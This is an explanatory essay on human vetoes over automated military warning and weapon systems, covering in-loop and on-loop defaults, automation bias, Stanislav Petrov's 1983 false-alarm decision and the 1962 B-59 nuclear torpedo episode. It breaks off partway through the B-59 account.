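# Nuclear false alarms and air-defense shootdowns as tests of the human veto

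## What is a human veto over an automatic system?

A human veto is a person's power to stop an action that a machine or another person has proposed or begun. Armed forces have depended on it since they began to connect sensors to weapons through computers. In 1957 the United States and Canada finished a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle to watch for Soviet bombers. At about the same time, one of the first computer networks connected early warning to the centers that controlled anti-aircraft missiles and fighters. By then the Soviet Union also had a missile that could reach the United States in under thirty minutes, according to Cortino and Murphy's *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026). That speed favored machines, but machines sometimes raise a false alarm, a warning of an attack that is not happening, and commanders kept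 people in a position to refuse.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, became famous for judging a missile warning false in 1983. Many accounts credit Vasili Arkhipov, an officer aboard a Soviet submarine, with preventing the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962. In other cases nobody refused in time. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, American Patriot missile batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft in 2003, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in 2024. Comparing these cases requires knowing how a warning turns into an action and at which points a person can stop it.

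### From a missile warning to a launch order

In the American nuclear warning system, satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile. Crews in warning centers must decide whether the signals amount to an attack, and what kind, before they report to their superiors. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, then informs the President, who alone can authorize a nuclear launch, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*.

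According to the Congressional Research Service, the President would then join an emergency call with the defense secretary and the country's most senior officers. They would present their assessment of the attack and the options for a response. To order a strike, the President would confirm his identity with personal codes and send the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for the nuclear forces, which would carry it out.

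Detection, assessment, consultation, decision and launch must all happen during the missile's flight. A missile from Russia would take about thirty minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organization, the United States needs two minutes to launch its land-based missiles and twelve to launch those on submarines. In a thirty-minute attack, that leaves between eighteen and twenty-eight minutes for everything before launch. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who give the President less than ten of those minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time needed to establish that an attack is under way, and arrives at two or three minutes at best. These estimates are compatible, since the larger one is only a ceiling. Both assume that the President wants to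 fire the land-based missiles before the attack destroys them, and a President willing to wait would have more time.

Almost all the opportunities to refuse come before the President's order. A duty crew can judge the signal false, a commander can advise that the evidence is too thin, and the President can decline to act. Once the President gives the order, neither the military nor Congress can overrule it. Officers must carry out lawful orders, and the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal. Lewis adds that nobody could cancel the order if the warning later turned out to be false.

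A duty officer low in this chain has no launch button, so the officer can veto only information. If an alarm goes no further without the officer's report, the officer can stop it by doing nothing. But if the alarm also appears on superiors' screens, the officer has to persuade them that the alarm they are looking at is false.

### From a radar echo to a missile

Air defense follows a similar sequence on a much smaller scale, often with no national leader involved in the decision. When a radar detects an object, the combat system opens a track, a record of that object with a number, position, speed and label. The label matters most. An operator or software assigns it to mark the object as friendly, unknown or hostile. On Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defense system, the label is based on the object's location, speed, electronic emissions and response to identification friend or foe (IFF)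 signals, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

IFF (identification friend or foe) is a radio exchange in which a ship or battery sends a query and a friendly aircraft's equipment returns the expected reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a fault in either side's equipment also produces silence. A 1991 Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, warned that the IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and advised crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, the crew had to assume the contact was an enemy.

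Once a track has a label, people are supposed to consider information the radar cannot supply, such as flight schedules and intelligence, and apply the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a crew may fire, before deciding whether to shoot. On Patriot, the US Army's air-defense missile system, an operator can also abort a missile in flight, but only in the seconds before it arrives. Shooting down one's own or an allied aircraft is called fratricide, or friendly fire. The same labeling mistake can also lead a crew to shoot down a civilian airliner.

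### What happens if the person does nothing

The most useful fact about any veto is the default, which is what the system does if the person does nothing. Suppose a museum connects a smoke detector to the sprinklers in a room full of paintings, and a night guard can check the room by camera. If the guard must press a button before any water flows, the guard is "in the loop," meaning that the system does not act until a person approves. If the sprinklers start thirty seconds after the alarm unless the guard presses a button to cancel, the guard is "on the loop," meaning that the system acts unless a person stops it.

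Suppose the guard needs forty seconds to bring up the camera and look. With the guard in the loop, a real fire burns ten seconds longer than it would have with the automatic timer. With the guard on the loop, smoke from burnt toast can set off the sprinklers and ruin the paintings before the guard has finished checking. The equipment and the guard are the same in both arrangements, and in both the museum can truthfully say that a human supervises the sprinklers. But when the guard is slow, distracted or absent, a false alarm soaks the paintings only in the on-the-loop arrangement.

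The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, draws roughly this line in different terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches "human in the loop" with the directive's semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. It matches "human on the loop" with supervised weapons, whose engagements an operator can monitor and halt. The 2023 directive, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts these supervised weapons as autonomous. They need no further input to fire, although the operator can override them. These definitions may change, since a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International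 Studies.

A weapon with a human "on the loop" can be safer than one with a human "in the loop", because a crew facing many incoming missiles may not have time to approve each shot. An earlier version of the Department of Defense directive allowed on-the-loop weapons for the local defense of occupied ships, vehicles and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. If the attack is real and the weapon holds fire by default, everyone it protects can die.

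The hardware doesn't determine the default either. Aegis can flag a threat and leave the firing to a sailor, or it can fire at anything that meets preset conditions unless a sailor halts it. Patriot has an equivalent pair of modes. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives a more recent example, the Altius drone from the American company Anduril. The company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each engagement, which would put that person in the loop. So the default has to be established for the particular day and crew.

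### Two ways to be wrong

A person with a veto can err by acting on a false alarm or by refusing to act on a true warning (a wrong refusal). All else being equal, making people more willing to refuse leads to fewer actions on false alarms but more wrong refusals.

Let *p* be the probability that the warning is true, *F* the loss from acting on a false alarm, and *R* the loss from a wrong refusal. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *F* from acting and *p* × *R* from refusing, so refusing is better when *p* is less than *F* / (*F* + *R*). If the two losses are equal, the person should refuse whenever the warning is more likely false than true. If a fire would cost the museum nine times as much as a soaking, the threshold falls to one in ten, and the guard should cancel the sprinklers only when more than 90 percent sure that there is no fire.

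In the nuclear case, *F* could be a nuclear war that nobody intended. The dispute is over *R*. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of prompt launch argue that time pressure could start a war by accident, and that a President without the option of a hasty launch would have to wait for better information. Defenders answer that the President can already wait, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. Both sides can point to the submarines, whose missiles might survive an attack on American soil. If they would survive, the President could refuse to launch on a warning and still be able to retaliate, so *R* is smaller than it might seem with missiles incoming. A ship's crew has no such reserve if the missile coming toward them is real.

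The value of *p* depends heavily on how rare real attacks are. If the museum's detector gives ten false alarms a year and the building has one real fire in a century, only about one alarm in a thousand is true. A guard who always pressed cancel without looking at the camera would be right about a thousand times for every real fire ignored. A correct refusal is therefore weak evidence of good judgment by itself, and the reasons for it also need to be examined.

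The people who set up a warning system make part of this choice in advance. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, a reading of a partly declassified Strategic Command instruction, describes a regional missile warning doctrine of accepting possible false warnings to gain more time to alert people in danger. This trade-off is sensible if the alert sends troops to shelters, but far worse if someone fires because of it.

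Cortino and Murphy describe an "always/never" requirement for American nuclear forces. The forces must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, and must never launch by accident or without presidential authority. The requirement guards against disobedience, sabotage and broken equipment. It gives much less protection against a false alarm that the President believes, because the resulting order would be properly authorized and the forces would be right to execute it.

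### Automation bias, and what only looks like it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to report. Kahn and colleagues divide it into errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The guard commits an error of commission if he starts the sprinklers because a light came on, without checking the camera, and an error of omission if he smells smoke but stays seated because the panel is dark.

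Both kinds of error can occur without a weapon or a crisis. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 local postmasters because people found mass theft easier to believe than a software error. They also discuss the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who had been watching a film, did not brake either. Experimenters have since measured how often people make such errors under controlled conditions.

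Two other failures produce similar accidents but call for different remedies. In the first, a person misreads a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly on USS Vincennes and showed the aircraft climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending. Closer attention to the display might have helped, but more suspicion of the computer would not have. The second failure is obedience. A sailor who fires because the captain gave an order may have no opinion about the radar. Obedience can also combine with automation bias, as when a captain trusts a wrong track and a sailor trusts the captain. The bias is then the captain's, so retraining the sailor to doubt screens would not correct it. A rough test for automation bias is to imagine that only the machine's output had been different. If the person would still have fired, automation bias is a poor explanation.

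### Five questions for each case

We can compare a Soviet bunker with the combat center of an American cruiser by asking five concrete questions. Stories about vetoes tend to focus instead on the officer's character, such as whether he was calm or panicked.

1. How much time was there? The count should start when the person learned that there was something to decide, which can be well after the sensor's first signal.

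2. What was the default? The answer has to cover the person's own place in the chain as well as the weapon at the end of it, because an officer's silence can pass an alarm along even where no missile flies without an order.

3. What independent evidence existed? Independent evidence is information that does not come from the sensor or software that raised the alarm. A ground radar can check a satellite. A second officer reading the same screen cannot, however senior.

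4. Who would pay for a wrong refusal? A ship's crew that wrongly holds fire may die of it, while the victims of a wrong shot are usually somebody else. Careers count as well, and superiors can punish either error.

5. Could the person in practice refuse? A right to refuse on paper is worth little to someone who lacks the training to recognize a bad track or the standing to contradict a commander. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, drew on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with Army air defense when he wrote that officials often treated the requirement for human control as met by little more than "a warm body" at the console. In the hands of a poorly trained crew, he concluded, an automated system is in effect fully automatic.

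## Why did Stanislav Petrov judge the 1983 missile warning false?

Stanislav Petrov judged the warning false mainly because starting a nuclear war with only five missiles made no sense, and because he knew the satellite system reporting them was new and faulty. He had no proof, and thirty years later he put the odds that the alarm was real at fifty-fifty. Almost everything historians know about his decision comes from interviews he gave a decade or more later, and his accounts differ on some points.

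The alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. According to the London research institute Chatham House, Soviet intelligence had been collecting signs of a surprise American attack since 1981, under an operation called RYaN. Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB when the operation began, now led the country. An officer on duty that month had some reason to think a missile warning might be true.

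### How the Oko satellites detected a launch

The Soviet Union already had radars around its borders, but a ground radar cannot detect a warhead until it rises above the horizon, so Soviet leaders would have had at most fifteen minutes' warning. Satellites that detected a missile's exhaust soon after launch could extend this to perhaps thirty minutes, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The satellite system was called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye."

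The Soviet warning satellites looked toward the edge of the Earth, rather than down at it as American ones do, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that this view was also meant to prevent false alarms. Sunlight reflected from clouds or snow had to pass through a lot of air to reach the satellite, and the air absorbed much of it.

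The Soviet Union got this view by using elongated orbits that rose from about 600 km to a peak of nearly 40,000 km over the Northern Hemisphere. Each satellite circled the Earth twice a day but could watch the American missile fields for only about six hours, according to Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*. Continuous coverage required at least four satellites. Seven were working on the night of the alarm, going by the launch and failure dates Podvig lists, though some accounts put nine in orbit.

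The satellites sent their images to Serpukhov-15, a control center about 70 km southwest of Moscow, where computers searched them for launches. The system had gone on combat duty only in 1982. Of its first thirteen satellites, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried a charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground. Eleven of the first 31 had blown up this way by the time engineers removed the charges in 1983.

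### The alarm and the phone call

Petrov was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel who spent most of his time improving Oko's software. He also worked regular twelve-hour shifts in the control center to stay familiar with the system, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which draws mainly on the journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*. Petrov was covering for a sick colleague that night.

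Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a red panel lit up with the word "launch." Petrov told the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that he sat staring at the panel for a few seconds. About a minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike." All five appeared to come from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Petrov later recalled shouting orders at his subordinates to stop them panicking.

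How far Petrov disobeyed depends on what his orders were. The BBC describes his job as registering and reporting launches, and calls his decision a breach of his instructions. Forden, Podvig and Postol write that his center had to validate each warning before forwarding it, so rejecting a false one would have been part of his job. Petrov told the BBC that the decision was the duty officer's, but that the rules required the officer to base it on the computer readouts. No rule limited how long he could think. By this account, he had the authority to call the alarm false but broke the rules by relying on something other than the computer.

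It is also unclear what would have happened if Petrov had done nothing. He remembered officers at the General Staff, the top military headquarters, calling him for information, so Forden and his co-authors thought the warnings might have gone straight there. Russia Matters reports as fact that the alert was automatic. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has since said that the system forwarded warnings automatically, especially when the computer counted more than one launch. If that is right, Petrov had to speak up to stop the alarm, contrary to the popular story that he saved the world by doing nothing.

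By most accounts, Petrov did speak up. He told the BBC that he phoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. The BBC wrote at the start of the same article that he decided not to report the launches, and Forden writes that he refused to pass the alert on. These versions are compatible if Petrov reported a broken system but not an attack. The statement by Forden, Podvig and Postol that he "took no action" is harder to reconcile with the phone call.

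Estimates of Petrov's decision time range from under five minutes to fifteen. The shortest comes from a note attached to a reprint of Forden, Podvig and Postol's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), which cites Hoffman's interview with Petrov and puts the decision less than five minutes after the alert began. Russia Matters gives ten minutes and Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* gives fifteen, but these figures are the time he supposedly had available, so he may well have used only part of it. After deciding, he waited. He said that after 23 minutes he realized nothing had happened, and that in a real strike he would already have known.

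### Sunlight on high clouds

It was still afternoon in Montana when the siren sounded. The satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, over a part of northern Europe where it was night. Forden, Podvig and Postol calculated that a straight line from the satellite through the Malmstrom missile field would have continued to the sun. Sunlight was therefore skimming over the field toward the satellite's infrared sensor.

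Clouds usually scatter sunlight widely, so little of it reaches any one point. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that clouds acted as mirrors. If the clouds were high, the reflected light also passed through less air on its way to the satellite. The designers had chosen a sideways view to suppress reflections, but in this alignment it made the reflection extremely bright, and its signal resembled that of missile exhaust. As more clouds began to reflect the light, the computer counted more launches.

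Forden and his co-authors present the cloud explanation as their best guess. They support it by noting that in 1984 the Soviet Union began keeping a warning satellite in geostationary orbit, fixed above one point on the equator, where it would view the missile fields from a second angle. This is weak evidence, because Podvig's history shows that the Soviet Union had already registered positions for such satellites in 1981 and planned to use some of them from 1982. The software fix is better evidence. According to Russia Matters, the program was rewritten to filter out such reflections more effectively, and the people who rewrote it could presumably examine the original data.

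### The grounds Petrov gave

The number of missiles was Petrov's best reason. Soviet briefings had taught him that an American first strike would be massive, because it would aim to destroy Soviet forces before they could fire back. Five missiles from a single base would have left nearly all of those forces intact and invited retaliation. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he said. He could reason this way within minutes, without waiting for a second sensor to confirm the warning.

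Petrov's judgment also depended on luck, because the number of missiles reported came from reflections off clouds over Montana. Forden thinks that the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake if the reflections had produced hundreds of false launches. Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because it showed so few missiles, so a count that high would have given him a reason to believe it.

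His second reason was that the system was new. False alarms are more common early in the life of a warning system, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American research and advocacy group. Petrov had been debugging the main computer for several weeks, Chatham House reports, and believed that the authorities had rushed the system into service.

Because of that experience, the strength of the warning also made him more suspicious. The console gave the alarm the highest reliability rating. Petrov told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and that he was not sure it could have passed them all under the circumstances. According to Chatham House, he believed the system was technically unable to give its highest rating in such conditions. An officer who knew only the console would probably have taken the top rating as a reason to report an attack.

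Petrov credited his civilian education, saying that he was the only officer on his team who had one and that his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command who knew him, thought that Petrov's training had not conditioned him to accept a computer's assessment as final. Petrov believed that any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm. Nobody can check this, but few duty officers could have had his knowledge of the software.

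The last reason, that ground radar showed nothing, is weaker than it sounds. A missile from Montana would have stayed below the radars' horizon for roughly the first half of its flight, so if Petrov decided within five minutes, the screens would have been empty whether or not an attack was under way. Empty screens would have been strong evidence about fifteen minutes after launch, but he had probably decided by then. Some retellings list the radar with his other reasons without mentioning this delay, and Petrov himself may have mixed up what he knew when he phoned with what he learned while waiting.

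The other checks were not much better. Petrov told the BBC that a group of "satellite radar operators" had registered no missiles, though the rules treated them as a support service. Chatham House reports that poor weather prevented visual confirmation, in which case the lack of a sighting proved little. It also reports that readings from other Oko satellites matched the alarm, but this was weak evidence too, because those satellites fed the same control center and shared the same basic design. Petrov therefore had almost no independent evidence either way when he decided, and he relied on what he knew about American strategy and the software.

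### Reasoning, instinct and even odds

In some interviews Petrov barely mentioned reasons, speaking instead of "a funny feeling in my gut." According to WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), he insisted to the end of his life that he had acted more on gut feeling than on logic. He also described a moral refusal, saying, "I told myself I won't be the cause of World War III." Chatham House suggests that both quick intuition and deliberate reasoning played a part. This is plausible because he had worked on the software for so long, and experts often notice that something is wrong before they can say what. But he may also have developed his tidy list of reasons partly because people kept asking him for one over the years.

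The moral refusal differs from the other explanations because a person can refuse to act on a warning even if they think it is as likely true as not. Petrov came close to describing this in 2013, when he told the BBC that he was never absolutely sure and that the odds had been 50-50.

Refusing at even odds is still right if acting on a false alarm would do more harm than dismissing a real one. Petrov said that nobody could have corrected his mistake if he had dismissed a real attack, but radar should have detected the warheads about fifteen minutes before impact. Soviet leaders would have lost the extra minutes that the satellites provided, which could have mattered a great deal, but they would still have had roughly as much warning as before Oko existed.

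### What happened to Petrov afterwards

General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defense forces, praised Petrov at first, and Petrov said he was promised a reward. Investigators then pressed him about why he had not written down the details as events unfolded, and he received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. Petrov believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat so that they would not have to admit to flaws in the equipment. In a 2004 interview, he said he did not get the reward because decorating him would have meant blaming people for the system, including the eminent scientists who built it.

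The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* says that the army denied Petrov promotions and reassigned him, and that he retired early. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he left in 1984 and was at one point so poor that he grew potatoes to survive. He also had a nervous breakdown, according to RFE/RL. Petrov denied that the army had forced him out. Whatever the motive for the reprimand, it marked the record of an officer whose refusal had been correct, which set a bad example for later officers in his position.

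The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s, through Votintsev's memoirs. Petrov received an award in New York in 2006 and the Dresden Prize in 2013, and a film about him, *The Man Who Saved the World*, appeared in 2014. He thought foreigners exaggerated his heroism and said he had been in the right place at the right moment. He died on 19 May 2017, and the news took about four months to spread.

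### Would a report of an attack have started a war?

According to Hoffman, whom Chatham House quotes, Petrov reported to the warning system's headquarters, which reported to the General Staff, and the General Staff would consult Andropov about retaliation. Headquarters, the General Staff and Andropov would each have had to accept an "attack" report from Petrov before the Soviet Union retaliated.

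Confirmation from Petrov would probably have carried weight at the warning headquarters because it would have matched the computer's alarm. Petrov thought nobody there would have objected. For about the first fifteen minutes, the General Staff would then have had the alarm and an officer's confirmation, but no radar evidence for or against an attack. After that, the radars should have detected warheads if the attack was real, and they would have detected none.

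If the leadership still believed the report, its next step would have been a preliminary command, which opened the communication channels for a launch order but did not itself launch missiles. Chatham House thinks this command might have been given if Petrov had reported differently. A false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds would then have brought the Soviet forces a step closer to firing.

The main dispute is over whether a false alarm, if believed, could have led directly to war. It could have if the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning, meaning before any American missile had landed. Podvig says it did not. He told Korducki, for *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025), that the Soviet Union would have decided to fire only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on its soil. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he said. Chatham House likewise reports that the Soviet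 posture is believed to have been launch under attack. Russian specialists usually use that phrase to mean a launch after the first explosions, though American officials use it to mean much the same as launch on warning.

The design of the warning system supports Podvig's view. His 2002 history shows that Oko watched the American missile fields but did not cover submarine-launched missiles, and that the military required it to detect an attack large enough to threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate, not isolated launches. A government that meant to fire on satellite data alone would have needed far better coverage, and the system was not designed to warn of an attack by five missiles. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations similarly denied that data from any single source could have led to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Russian government had an obvious interest in saying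 this, but Podvig reached the same conclusion from the hardware and the procedures.

In 2000, however, Podvig and his co-authors wrote that the launch arrangements of the time were unclear and called the incident "all but disastrous." We also can't be sure from written procedures what frightened leaders would have done. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, accepts that Soviet leaders would presumably have wanted more than one source, but adds that they would have assumed they had only minutes to decide.

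Blair put more weight on the mood of the Soviet command than on its procedures. He described a whole system expecting an attack and ready to retaliate very quickly, and thought the false alarm was the closest the United States had come to an accidental nuclear war. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis has also spoken as though reporting an attack would have led to war. Neither explains why Soviet leaders would have retaliated when radar showed no missiles and their procedure was to wait for explosions. The leaders would have had to abandon that procedure within half an hour, which is possible in a panic but much less likely than the popular story implies.

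Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, feared another route to war, in which Soviet leaders would think, "The Americans may attack, so we better attack first." Podvig's argument about the plan for retaliation does not rule this out, because leaders who struck first would not have been following that plan. But the false alarm could have provoked such a decision only while the leaders still believed it, and by the time the missiles should have landed, everyone would have known that there were none.

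On this evidence, Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war. His call more likely spared his superiors some dangerous minutes and removed a small chance of something much worse, though nobody can say how small. Podvig still credits him with "courage and guts" for contradicting a computer the military was fiercely proud of. But if Podvig is right about the procedures, the strongest protection that night was the default at the top of the chain of command, which was to keep Soviet missiles in their silos until something exploded, whatever Petrov reported.

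## What kept submarine B-59 from firing its nuclear torpedo in 1962?

In the most detailed account, an officer, Vasili Arkhipov, noticed an American warship signaling the Soviet submarine B-59 with a lamp and cancelled a dive that the captain had just ordered. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought aircraft were attacking and had also told the crew to ready two torpedo tubes, one of which held a nuclear torpedo. This account rests on memories that survivors published decades later. The witnesses disagree about where the dangerous moment occurred, and some of Savitsky's fellow commanders doubted that he ever gave the torpedo order.

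Unlike Petrov, who doubted a computer, Arkhipov restrained a person, and no automatic system played any part. The case therefore bears on how isolation and stress affect a commander and on the value of a second officer's consent, but not on whether people trust machines too much.

### The hunt for the submarine

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left the Soviet Arctic on 1 October 1962 for the Cuban port of Mariel, where the Soviet navy planned a base. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that each submarine carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and that the US Navy did not know about these weapons. President Kennedy announced a blockade of Cuba on 22 October, and the next day Moscow ordered the submarines to take up patrol areas in the Atlantic.

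Savitsky commanded B-59, and Ivan Maslennikov was its political officer, the Communist Party's representative aboard. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the brigade that included all four submarines. He held the same rank as Savitsky, and Komarov's Russian history of the submarines' part in the crisis, *Подводники в Карибском кризисе* (2022), calls him the senior officer aboard. The brigade had a separate commander, although Peace News describes Arkhipov as commander of the whole flotilla.

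A diesel submarine runs on batteries under water and needs air to recharge them, but American aircraft kept forcing B-59 to dive before it could finish recharging. Viktor Mikhailov, a navigation officer whose memoir Komarov quotes, recalled that by the end the submarine was moving at two to four knots with only emergency lighting. The temperature was 45 to 50°C in most compartments and over 60°C in the motor room. Carbon dioxide had reached a dangerous level, and men fainted on watch.

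The officers also knew very little about what was happening above them. To receive messages from Moscow, B-59 had to come up near the surface at set times in daylight, and almost every time it did, it detected an aircraft's radar. The crew learned about the crisis mostly from snatches of American public radio. Arkhipov (1997) says in *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* that they understood the situation was tense but found out only after returning home that it had been on the verge of war.

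The US Navy had orders to make the submarines surface and identify themselves, but not to attack them. Its signal was four or five practice depth charges, each about the size of a hand grenade, after which a submarine was supposed to surface heading east. Washington sent this procedure to Moscow on 24 October. The Soviet commanders later said they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), an American institute that publishes declassified documents. Peace News says B-59 did receive it. Komarov leaves the question open, noting that B-59 eventually surfaced at the recommended course and speed. If Savitsky knew the signal, he had less reason to take the explosions for an attack.

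Komarov reconstructs the day from the American ships' logs. Three destroyers found B-59 by sonar on the afternoon of 27 October, and by 5:33 p.m. they had dropped at least 15 practice charges. Orlov, in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, compared the experience to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody pounded it with a sledgehammer. B-59 surfaced after dark, at 8:24 p.m. according to one version of the logs and shortly after 8:50 according to another. At 8:52 an American aircraft began making low passes over the submarine, using bright lights to photograph it.

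### What the witnesses said

Vadim Orlov headed the radio-intercept team on B-59. He told his story to the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, who made it public in 1995 and included it in a 2002 book. According to Orlov, the crisis happened while the submarine was submerged. After about four hours of pursuit, he said, something stronger than the earlier charges exploded near the hull. Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach Moscow, summoned the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to make it ready, shouting, "We will die, but we will sink them all."

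In Orlov's published account, Savitsky then "was able to rein in his wrath," consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov credits the captain with controlling himself and does not describe Arkhipov refusing anything. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, a report on a conference in Havana in October 2002, gives a different account, in which only a third officer's intervention stopped an attack. It also quotes Thomas Blanton, then director of the National Security Archive, as saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world." Orlov attended the conference and may have said more there than he did in the book.

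Arkhipov gave his only known public account in Moscow in 1997, the year before he died. He was angry about Mozgovoi's newspaper article, which he called part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. He said the danger came while the submarine was on the surface. Aircraft flew 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower, the raised structure from which officers command a surfaced submarine, and fired more than 300 shells. He said the captain could have "instinctively" ordered an emergency dive after the first burst, and once they were under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at them.

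Arkhipov said this did not happen because the searchlights had blinded everyone on the bridge a second or more before the firing began, leaving Savitsky physically unable to give an order. When he could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was shooting past the submarine. Arkhipov did not mention B-59's nuclear torpedo or anything he had done himself. The National Security Archive (2022) reads the talk as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the torpedo. That is a lot to infer from a hypothetical example, although Arkhipov had obvious reasons to protect the navy and a dead colleague.

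Anatoly Leonenko, who was in charge of B-59's torpedoes, described two orders to ready torpedo tubes in a memoir that Komarov quotes. While B-59 was submerged, Savitsky told him to ready the stern tubes, which held conventional torpedoes for self-defense. The submarine then surfaced, and Savitsky, Arkhipov and a signalman climbed to the bridge. Aircraft came in with searchlights, firing so loudly that people in the control room could not hear one another. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to ready tube 1, which held the nuclear torpedo, and tube 2.

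The signalman got stuck in the hatch with his searchlight and delayed Savitsky, who as captain had to go below last. Arkhipov noticed that an American ship was signaling and cancelled the dive. The officers signaled back that the submarine was Soviet and that the Americans should stop their provocation. After a while the firing and the low passes ended.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, told much the same story in a 2012 interview with the National Security Archive. He said Savitsky believed war had begun, and that Arkhipov called him back and calmed him down. Savitsky's command never reached the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo. Ketov was not aboard B-59, so he must have learned this from someone else.

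Other commanders in the brigade did not believe it. Nikolai Shumkov, captain of the submarine B-130, said in 2002 that nothing of the kind had happened on any of the boats. However, Burr and Blanton repeat a story about Shumkov from a book by the American naval officer Peter Huchthausen. As American ships dropped charges on B-130, Shumkov ordered his torpedoes readied, including the nuclear one, to impress his political officer. The officer guarding the weapon objected that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov later told his subordinates that he had never meant to fire it. If the story is right, Shumkov's denial was too sweeping, and a captain could order a nuclear torpedo readied without intending to use it.

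Savitsky left no account. His widow told Komarov that he and Arkhipov had disagreed about what happened, but Komarov gives no details. The commanders did not mention an incident on B-59 in the report they drafted in December 1962. The National Security Archive infers that they were keeping it secret, though they would also have left it out if they thought nothing important had happened. Komarov doubts that written proof will ever appear. Crews destroyed the rough pencil log after a set time, and a captain would hardly have entered an unauthorized nuclear order in the clean copy.

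### Under water or on the conning tower?

The witnesses agree that B-59 was in terrible condition, that its officers had little idea what was going on, that the American tactics frightened them, and that nobody fired. Peace News, summarizing Serhii Plokhy's history *Nuclear Folly*, says that Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov all described an order to ready the nuclear torpedo under water. But in the passages Komarov quotes, Leonenko talks about conventional torpedoes at the stern, and Mikhailov describes the heat, the empty batteries and the searchlights but mentions no torpedo order.

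Leonenko is the better witness to the underwater order because he carried it out himself. Orlov worked with radios, and Shumkov thought Orlov could not have been close enough to overhear Savitsky discussing the weapon with Arkhipov. Orlov may have heard Savitsky shouting about torpedoes and assumed, then or later, that he meant the nuclear one. The timing also fits Orlov's account poorly. He describes a heavy explosion, an outburst and then a decision to surface, but the last charges that Komarov dates from the destroyers' logs came almost three hours before B-59 surfaced. Helicopters also dropped signaling charges that day, so the gap does not disprove his account.

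The decisive moment more likely came in the conning tower. Arkhipov, Leonenko and Ketov all put the greatest danger there, and the American logs confirm that an aircraft began its passes as soon as the submarine surfaced. Peace News reports that Gary Slaughter, a young officer on the destroyer USS Cony, remembered using a lamp to send his captain's apology for the aircraft's behavior. Leonenko remembered the lamp too, but thought the Americans had used it to ask whose ship it was.

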